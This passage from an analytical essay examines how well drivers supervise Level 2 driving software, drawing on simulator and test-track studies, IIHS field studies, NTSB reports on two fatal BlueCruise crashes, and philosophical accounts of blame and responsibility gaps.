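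Lee and colleagues tested 48 drivers on simulated city streets at 30 mph, both driving by hand and supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians stepped into the road and oncoming cars turned across the driver's path, and drivers received no alerts. They looked at these hazards equally early in both conditions, but when the software was driving they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1 second later, or about 9 to 14 metres further on. When a pedestrian approached from the left, drivers typically began to respond about half a second before the pedestrian became an actual hazard if they were driving by hand, and about 0.4 seconds afterwards if they were supervising the software. Drivers supervising the software were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and then stopped.

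The drivers knew that the software could not respond to any hazard, and they met one about every minute, so misplaced trust and rarity do not explain the delay well. They were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait and may explain part of the delay. Tesla owners have a similar reason, because braking switches the software off even if the pedestrian they braked for then stops at the kerb. But a supervising driver who waits until a hazard is certain loses the chance to slow down early and gently, which is how many emergencies can be avoided.

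### The obstacle that drivers watched and hit

The carmakers' case assumes that a driver who is watching the road can step in. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing automated driving. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 for half an hour as it followed another car almost faultlessly at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The driver could first see the obstacle from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds, or 60 metres, remained.

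In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions that called the vehicle a "self-driving car" but asked them to supervise it. They got no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when an obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself. Only six people steered away, five of them after the braking had begun.

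In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so the remaining 76 people had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All received warnings if they looked away too much. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on the limits of the system and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had been told, during half an hour of training with videos, that the software did not detect objects in the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

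Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to, a difference small enough to be chance. Seven of the nine who crashed in the first group had their hands on the wheel. The warnings had kept drivers' eyes on the road, and all but one of the 76 were looking ahead throughout the final two seconds.

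Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to avoid the obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 7, these drivers rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, against 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop".

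Pipkorn and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of the same 76 drivers to see where the delay arose. Drivers with high and low trust both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 low-trust drivers. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked. The rule about holding the wheel did not affect when drivers steered.

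Expectation therefore explains the last few seconds well, but the experiments don't rule out distraction as a contributing cause. Among the trained drivers, 56% of those who crashed had glanced away between five and ten seconds before the obstacle, compared with 18% of the others. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a separate analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the half-hour drive. Drivers also rated their trust only after the event, and having just hit something may have affected their answers.

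The setting may have made people more passive than they would be on a motorway. The obstacles were harmless, researchers were sitting in the car, and some of the drivers who hit the garbage bag said it probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Real danger would surely have prompted more of them to act. But these drivers had only half an hour to build up trust, while owners have months.

Trust can also build quickly on public roads. In *Do you trust me?*, a 2023 study, most drivers who had spent a couple of hours with an apparently automated car, secretly steered by an experimenter in the back seat, did not intervene when it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. Not intervening was reasonable there because the car was already avoiding the hazard. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, not intervening led to a crash. In the seconds before a car should respond, a driver may be unable to tell whether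 it will.

Nearly three-quarters of the drivers avoided the obstacle, but the study shows that a driver who is watching cannot always intervene. It also shows a limit of hands-on rules. Holding the wheel helped Hussain and colleagues' drivers when the car drifted out of its lane, but it did not help people who were waiting for the car to steer around an obstacle.

### Better software, worse supervision

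As software improves, drivers have fewer failures to catch, but they may also catch a smaller share of them. The number that get through is

uncaught failures = failure rate × share the driver misses

The figures below are invented to show how the two can offset each other.

| Failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Uncaught failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
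| 30 | 20% | 6 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 |

Reducing software failures from 100 to 10 per million miles makes the car no safer here, because drivers miss ten times as large a share of them. At 30 failures per million miles, the software and driver together are slightly less safe than at 100, even though the software fails less than a third as often.

It is unknown whether real drivers get worse this fast. In the signal detection model, the share of hazards that drivers missed only about doubled when hazards went from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so the rarity of failures alone would not cancel out the improvement. The rest of the decline would have to come from growing trust, longer glances away from the road and the expectation that the car will cope. Victor and colleagues' 28% can't show how fast drivers get worse, because it describes one kind of obstacle after one half-hour drive with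 one level of reliability.

To replace the invented figures, researchers would need to count every serious error the software makes, including those that drivers correct, across successive versions of the same system. Carmakers can record each time a driver takes over, but many takeovers are precautions, so researchers would have to reconstruct, probably in simulation, what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. They would also have to sort the errors by how much time they leave the driver to react, since an update might fix the slow, obvious ones but not those that nobody could catch. Crash statistics such as Tesla's aren't enough, because they measure the driver and the software together and miss uncaught failures that don't cause a crash.

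Carmakers can reply, with good reason, that sufficiently reliable software makes driving safer even if no one is watching. At worst, drivers miss every failure, so once the software in this example fails fewer than five times per million miles, it is safer than the original combination even if every driver is asleep. If software keeps improving, any period in which better software makes the roads more dangerous should be temporary, and it may never happen.

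That reply is about safety and doesn't justify blaming the driver for the failures that remain. Drivers miss five failures per million miles in both the first and third rows of the table. But they catch 19 out of 20 failures in the first row and only half in the third, so a miss in the third row is much weaker evidence that the driver did anything wrong.

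## How drivers behave on real roads, and whether monitoring keeps them attentive

Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained people to step in when the software made a mistake. In his own Tesla, he at first used FSD mainly on highways. Then he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough that he made a habit of using it there. In the autumn of 2025, FSD was driving him and his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area when the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other during a turn. Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and turned it to take over, but the car hit a wall. He got a concussion, and the children were unhurt.

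Krikorian wrote in 2026 that he had known about complacency from his work and that the software had lulled him anyway. His memory of the crash is hazy, and he doesn't claim that the software caused it, but he clearly describes how his trust grew over three years of smooth trips, which no laboratory session can reproduce. One driver's story can't show how common this is, so researchers have filmed drivers for weeks at a time.

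### A month on camera

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent two Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area, who each drove one for four weeks as they would their own car. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports how much of their highway time these drivers spent handling a phone, working the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing similar things. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups.

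| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B did these things about half as often with the software on as when they drove by hand. In the next two weeks, their rate with the software on more than tripled. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on them from the start.

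Some of these figures are based on little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use among ten people, or roughly nine minutes of distraction. The statistical estimates are therefore imprecise. Group B's odds of distraction with the software on rose 4.4-fold between the two fortnights, but the true increase could plausibly be anything from 1.2-fold to 16-fold. Group A's odds rose 3.3-fold, which was not statistically significant. Almost all of group B's increase was in eating, grooming and similar activities, which a person can do while looking at the road, and the group's use of electronics fell.

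Drivers also let go of the wheel more, though how much varied widely. In the second fortnight, group A's odds of having both hands off were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand, yet they still held the wheel about 94% of the time. Group B almost never let go. IIHS later corrected its analysis of group A because of errors in coding the footage, and set aside data from a second car, a Range Rover Evoque, that had not gone through the same checks. According to the notice on IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the corrected effects were larger than the original ones.

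Krikorian repeats a more alarming figure, which he credits to IIHS, that drivers were over six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. The closest match in the Volvo study is a 5.95-fold rise between the fortnights in group A's odds of handling a phone with cruise control on. But their odds also rose fourfold when they drove by hand, so much of the increase may have come from getting used to the car or the cameras. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten drivers handled their phones more in the second fortnight only when driving by hand. The sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence that cruise control makes drivers less attentive, though it may well do so.

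The Volvo drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone may switch it on in order to eat a sandwich, or may use it on an empty stretch where they would have eaten anyway. Film can't separate these possibilities from an effect of the software itself. It also can't show why group C differed from the others, because the researchers recruited people who drove more on highways for that group and, in training them, put more emphasis on the system's benefits. To isolate the effect of the software, the researchers would have had to randomize whether it was available on each trip.

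The cause may not matter much for supervision, though. If drivers switch the software on because they want to do something else, it still runs when they are least inclined to watch it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a 2024 IIHS comparison of Nissans and BMWs. Cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less than the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. IIHS concluded that Level 2 was a convenience feature rather than a safety feature. The study is poor evidence about today's FSD, because the cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and it compared cars with and without the systems, whether or not drivers were using them. But it does not support the idea that driver and software together are automatically safer.

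### What the car can measure

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts when they seem not to be. Older systems measure torque, the slight turning force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel. They can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Newer systems use a camera to estimate the direction of the driver's head and eyes.

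Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, according to the NTSB, the software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windshield, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. It counts drivers as attentive only when they are looking at the windshield. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. A driver looking at the instrument display gets the visual warning first and the chime three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

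The Mach-E's camera system was built to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature detects irregular steering, so it works only while the driver is steering by hand.

In 2020, Tesla's Autopilot, an older relative of FSD, monitored drivers only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent alerts, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people new to such systems responded to these measures over a month of driving a Tesla Model 3.

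The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the driver locked out of Autopilot, 12 of them involving the same person.

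Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The film showed that, around the alerts, drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often as the month went on. A carmaker that counted only the escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become much more attentive. Drivers had learned to answer the reminder before it escalated. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared this to training, saying that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

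The result comes from only 14 people, monitored by a torque sensor in the steering wheel. A camera, which Tesla now uses, would have caught some of what they were doing. But any monitor gives drivers a reason to do whatever it measures, and a camera measures where their eyes point, so drivers could satisfy it by looking at the road while thinking about something else.

### What ratings ask for

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA guidelines recommend that in-car screens be designed so that no single glance away from the road needs to last more than two seconds, but they don't cover driver monitoring.

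Safety rating programs set stricter standards. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's head or eyes, and it requires their monitors to detect both single long glances away and repeated short ones that add up. NTSB says IIHS's tests are also stricter than anything in US regulation. But ratings are voluntary, so a carmaker can accept a poor score and keep selling the car.

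Detecting glances that add up may sound like a technicality. It might have made a difference in San Antonio.

### San Antonio: one second in five

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise on in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

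The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man on his way to a charging station, was following directions on the central screen. The car had told him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. Over the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded this sequence:

| Where he looked | For how long |
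|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. Each glance reset the five-second timer, so it never passed 1.6 seconds and the system classed him as attentive throughout. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A monitor that added up his glances could have detected this.

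None of the driver's glances at the screen exceeded NHTSA's two-second guideline, but he looked back at the road too briefly to see that the Honda wasn't moving. A distant stopped car looks much like one driving away until it starts to look larger. At that hour, with little traffic, he also had no reason to expect a stopped car, and rare hazards are easier to miss.

He later told Ford's staff that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may have believed it, since drivers can misjudge how attentive they are.

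The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had time at least to begin avoiding the Honda. A driver ahead of the Ford had just avoided it by changing lanes. She was steering and controlling her speed herself, and people who supervise software tend to respond later than people who drive by hand, but that delay would probably not have mattered with 12 seconds of clear view.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to keep the car from braking suddenly for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the system was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on and didn't respond either. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to recognise a stationary car reliably at that speed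 in the dark, and attributed this to sensor limits across the industry. Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car.

The equipment worked roughly as Ford had designed it, and the driver was the only reliable safeguard. The manual told him to keep his eyes on the road at all times, so he didn't need to know about the 65 mph limit to know that he should. But if he had known that the car would not slow down at all for a stopped vehicle, he might have watched the road differently.

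### Philadelphia: eyes forward

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia with hands-free BlueCruise on, doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, again without braking or steering. The crash killed both of the other drivers, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

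The Ford's driver was 23. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and a later test also found THC from cannabis. The car had alerted her once to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her as looking through the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

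But a still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, showed what looked like a phone in her hand. Investigators tested another Mach-E with a volunteer and found that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the driver's line of sight. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and nobody could examine the phone itself, so the NTSB says only that she was probably using it. She had drunk enough that she might have missed the stopped cars even if she had been looking at the road.

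She also had less time than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved, and at her speed the Elantra could have been in view for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time. BlueCruise kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, so investigators could not tell when that car moved out of the way. The NTSB's judgement that she had enough time applies most clearly to a sober, attentive driver keeping to the speed limit.

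### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. In San Antonio, it attributed this to the driver being distracted, probably by the navigation screen, because of overreliance on BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, it cited the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed that distraction to the driver's overreliance on the system and misuse of it.

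It listed the design of the cars as a contributing factor in both cases. In San Antonio, the car's systems had failed to detect the Honda. The Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, may also have contributed by stopping where he did. In Philadelphia, Ford had chosen to let BlueCruise run far above the speed limit, even through roadworks.

The NTSB listed the weaknesses in the monitoring among its findings but not in the probable cause of either crash. That seems right. The San Antonio driver had looked up after an alert eight seconds before the crash and then gone back to the screen, so nobody can say whether one more alert would have saved the man in the Honda. Yet the monitor was meant to keep the driver watching, and in both cars it recorded the driver as attentive until impact.

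NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to build monitors that add up short distractions, distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at an object in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers can currently turn it off, and to restrict speeding. It asked NHTSA to require effective monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and to make those cars record what the systems are doing and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The sixth recommendation was for the US Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing such systems. NTSB also repeated an older call for technology that detects drunk drivers.

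None of this is binding. In 2017 the NTSB asked for better crash data from automated systems, and in this report it closed those requests and recorded the response as unacceptable.

### What the cars did not record

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The police could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

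In San Antonio, the module that stores what the car's sensors detect saved nothing about the crash. Investigators knew where the driver was looking to within a fifth of a second, but not whether any sensor had detected the Honda. Neither car recorded whether its speed-limit feature was in use. Gaps like these can affect who is blamed, because the surviving evidence may show the driver's lapse in detail but leave the software's role unclear.

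Differences in the crash data that cars send to their manufacturers distort the national figures. Manufacturers must report serious Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, but only once they know about them. Tesla's cars usually notify the company automatically, while Ford's data programmes don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. The gap probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety, so nobody can use these numbers to rank the two systems.

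US rules for crash recorders now require data from the 20 seconds before a crash, up from five, but they still don't require data on automation. NHTSA planned to consider adding it but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union requires new cars to record the status of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in practice should cover most of what a Level 2 system does.

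### Asleep in Fairfield

Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and flashing lights into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside, who had been dealing with an earlier fatal crash, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car*. Both officers have since left hospital. The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

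The driver's statement is the main evidence that FSD was active. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that investigators had not confirmed it, and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The car's logs could show whether the software was on, what it detected and whether it tried to wake him. Without waiting for the logs, the highway patrol restated the rule that technology "does not relieve drivers of their responsibility to safely operate their vehicles", in a warning quoted in Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*. The authorities had not announced any charges at that point.

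A driver who says the car was driving may be telling the truth or making an excuse. In October 2025, a Tesla hit a police car in South Barrington, Illinois. Its driver admitted falling asleep and blamed Autopilot. Jalopnik's *Sleeping Driver Crashes Tesla Into Cop Car, Blames Autopilot Because Of Course* pointed out that nobody knew whether the system had been on. Police still arrested and charged the driver.

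If the Fairfield driver's account is true, two safeguards failed, because the software drove into a marked closure and the monitor let him stay in charge of it while he was asleep. Sleep should be one of the easier things for a camera to detect, since the eyes are closed. If the account is false, the crash shows only that people fall asleep at the wheel, which was happening long before cars could steer themselves.

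### The eyes and the mind

Better monitoring would probably prevent some crashes. Much of the inattention on real roads is more obvious than the subtle kind psychologists measure with button presses. Drivers look at screens, drink or sleep, and a well-designed system could detect a good deal of that. Alerts bring drivers' eyes back to the road, usually within seconds. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, nearly all the drivers who got warnings were looking ahead when it mattered.

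But more than a quarter of these drivers still hit the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera would have classed them as attentive because their eyes were on the road. Monitoring where drivers look, and for how long, cannot detect that expectation. Alexandra Mueller, who led IIHS's Tesla study, similarly said that the reminders were very effective at changing what drivers did, but that carmakers still had to ensure that this meant "more attentive driving".

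None of these studies randomly assigned drivers to better or worse alerts and then tested whether those with better alerts caught more hazards. Carmakers would need such a trial to show that monitoring makes drivers supervise the software effectively, and it would have to run for months, since IIHS's drivers were still adapting in their fourth week. Stricter monitoring could also backfire. About half of the Tesla warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, and a driver who gets a pointless reminder every few miles has good reason to treat it as a nuisance.

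Carmakers can also make drivers' lapses less deadly with automatic emergency braking, which can protect people in a stopped car whether or not the approaching driver is supervising. From September 2029, a US rule will require these systems on most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to engage at up to about 90 mph. A car meeting that standard could have avoided the Philadelphia crash on its own if it had been travelling at the speed limit. In San Antonio, by the NTSB's illustrative calculation, such braking might have cut the impact speed from 74 mph to 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

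Monitoring also creates evidence about the driver, though it is better evidence of inattention than of attention. A driver who looks away again after two alerts has been warned and can hardly plead ignorance. But a log that records a driver as attentive doesn't prove that they were paying attention, as the Philadelphia case shows, let alone that they could have stopped the crash.

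## When a person can be blamed for what a car did

Four hypothetical drivers are supervising the same Level 2 software on the same motorway. In each case, a van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car, the software doesn't brake, and the driver's car hits the stopped one. An attentive driver steering by hand would have narrowly avoided the crash. The first driver sees the stopped car at once but brakes a second too late because he expects the software to brake. The second is looking at the road but thinking about work, the third is reading a message on his phone, and the fourth has nodded off.

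All four had the same legal duty, and none of them prevented the crash. Whether they all deserve blame depends on what blame requires.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people deserve blame for something only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. A driver who has a stroke at the wheel lacks control. If a stranger has secretly cut the brakes, the driver also doesn't know that the car can't stop.

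All four drivers had a working brake pedal, the kind of control that carmakers emphasise. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that blame requires more than this power to affect events. They build on a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which focuses on the mental process, or "mechanism", that leads to an action.

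Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of situations, it must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may not meet this requirement, because they may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but be unable to do it. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which it becomes when they come to see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them because of those choices. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter can't blame the coin for the result, because they chose to decide that way.

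We can test whether each driver responds to reasons by imagining a police car pulling alongside. The phone reader would put the phone down, so their behaviour does respond to reasons. The sleeper wouldn't notice. The daydreamer would probably concentrate for a few minutes and then drift again, since effort alone can't hold attention for long. The watcher would have braked at once if they had known that the software wouldn't, so they mainly lacked knowledge.

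The driver knew that the software could fail. But unlike someone tossing a coin, who knows that the next result is random, a driver who has had hundreds of smooth trips has evidence that the car will brake, though they may trust it too much.

Fischer and Ravizza also discuss blame for failing to act, which is what people usually hold against a supervising driver. In one example, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to swim out, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. They conclude he is to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Suppose a driver is on the phone when the car swerves into a cyclist too fast for anyone to react. By the same reasoning, the driver is to blame for not watching, but not for the injury.

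### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn create such gaps.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With ordinary machines, someone usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from it.
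3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from training and experience, often in a form that its makers can't read or fully check, and some errors are unavoidable.
4. The makers therefore can't predict or prevent a particular error.
5. The operator can't either, because the machine often works too fast for a person to follow or has more information than the person does.
6. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for that error.

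Matthias compares such an operator to a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician.

A supervising driver puts step 5 in doubt, because they are in the car, can override the software, and may see a stopped car that it has failed to detect. Matthias considered having people check a machine that diagnoses cancer, but dismissed the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. More than a million Tesla customers now pay for software that they supervise in roughly this way. Their supervision closes the gap for only some errors, because step 5 still holds when an error leaves no time to react. The research on attention adds a reason that Matthias didn't give, which is that people may be unable to keep watching.

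Step 4 is also weaker for cars than for machines that learn while they work. Carmakers generally train their software before releasing it, so they can test each version and estimate how often it will fail to detect a stopped car. Matthias says that such statistics don't help with responsibility because they can't guarantee that a machine won't err, but this seems too strict. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian they will hit, but knows enough to deserve blame for driving. A company that knows roughly how often its software fails can likewise be held responsible for selling it.

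Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps exist but point out that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault. They think society can tolerate such gaps if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and haven't sacrificed some people's safety for the benefit of others.

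Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, what counts as reasonable care with this technology. The objection is strong for supervised cars, because the United States doesn't even have a performance standard for driver monitoring, whereas bridge builders work to detailed engineering codes.

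### A duty that people cannot perform

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether the law may blame people for failing to intervene when an automated car is about to crash. They accept a duty to intervene as long as it makes the roads safer than the software would alone. If automated cars cut accidents by 15% and watchful drivers cut deaths by another 15%, drivers would have a moral obligation to watch. But the duty covers only dangers that a driver could reasonably have anticipated in time.

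They doubt that drivers could perform this duty once cars drive as safely as the average person, and add that drivers might cause crashes by overriding software that was working correctly. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. With somewhat better software, a driver would be watching for an event that happens about once every 2 million kilometres, or once in 133 years at 15,000 kilometres a year. Today's Level 2 software needs correcting far more often than that, so the objection will become stronger as the software improves.

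Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically can't intervene in time, it is a form of defamation to say that a driver's inattention killed someone. They borrow the point from the legal philosophers Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who hold that the state must tell the truth when it condemns a person. A driver who was watching the road has a strong defence if most people would have braked as late, and so does a driver who was daydreaming if most people's minds would have drifted. A driver who was reading a phone has a weaker defence, because someone who was looking at the road might well have avoided the crash.

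Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's two tests are whether the duty to watch saves lives and whether the driver had a real chance to prevent the crash. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same case. If drivers catch half of the software's dangerous errors, the duty is worth keeping, but a driver who misses one may not have been negligent.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject the common view that a careless driver who kills someone deserves far more blame than an equally careless driver who gets home safely. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a version of that view, known as moral luck. They object that every drive puts others at some risk, so there is no sharp line between faultless and slightly careless driving where luck could start to matter. If they are right, the phone reader deserves about as much blame as any driver who read messages on the same road and hit nothing.

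### Blame for switching it on

Even if a driver's lapse was involuntary, the driver chose to switch on the software. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for a lapse because an earlier free choice led to it. The standard example is a drunk driver who is too impaired to control the car but was sober when they decided to drink, knowing they would drive.

Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen where that choice might lead. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that people often couldn't. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that a person need foresee only the general kind of outcome, not the details. On that view, an owner whose manual warns of sudden errors can foresee that the software will make one. They are less able to foresee that they won't catch it, because people judge their own attention poorly. Awkwardly, an owner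 who has read the research on attention therefore has less excuse than one who believed the advertisements.

A bigger difference between the two cases is that drinking before driving is already wrong, so it can make the driver blameworthy for what follows. Switching on Level 2 software is legal, and if Tesla's safety figures are right, it reduces the risk to other people. A reasonable choice doesn't become blameworthy just because it ends badly. Carmakers therefore can't easily claim both that the software makes driving much safer and that drivers are to blame for an involuntary lapse because they switched it on.

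Tracing blame back to an earlier choice is more convincing when that choice was worse, such as keeping the software on after repeated alerts. The clearest case is a driver who falls asleep. People usually feel sleepy first, and a driver who carries on regardless is in much the same position as a drunk driver. This doesn't apply to a driver who had no warning because of an undiagnosed sleep disorder.

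Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a related duty for airline pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they should in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check may be to blame for being unable to act later. But pilots depend on engineers and inspectors, and designers have a duty to make the check possible. Ford's manual left out the 65 mph limit on braking for stopped cars, so Ford bears responsibility for the San Antonio driver's ignorance of it.

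### Negligence without an earlier choice

People also blame one another for lapses that no earlier decision explains. In his 2009 book *Who Knew?*, the philosopher George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she picks up her children from school. A dispute there distracts her, and she forgets about the dog. She did not choose to forget, and picking up her children was not reckless, but many people would still blame her.

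Sher explains this without tracing. He argues that a person can be responsible for a wrong they didn't recognise if they had evidence of it, missing that evidence fell below a standard that applied to them, and their own attitudes, dispositions and traits caused them to miss it.

The daydreamer had evidence of the danger, since the stopped car was in plain view. Whether they fell below the standard of care depends on which standard applies. Tesla and the law tell drivers to watch at all times, which a daydreaming driver fails to do. A standard based on how well a careful person can keep watching for forty minutes would excuse many daydreamers. The case of the watcher, who saw the obstacle but waited too long for the car to avoid it, is similar, since many drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study did the same. A standard that so many people fail after half an hour is hard to call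 reasonable.

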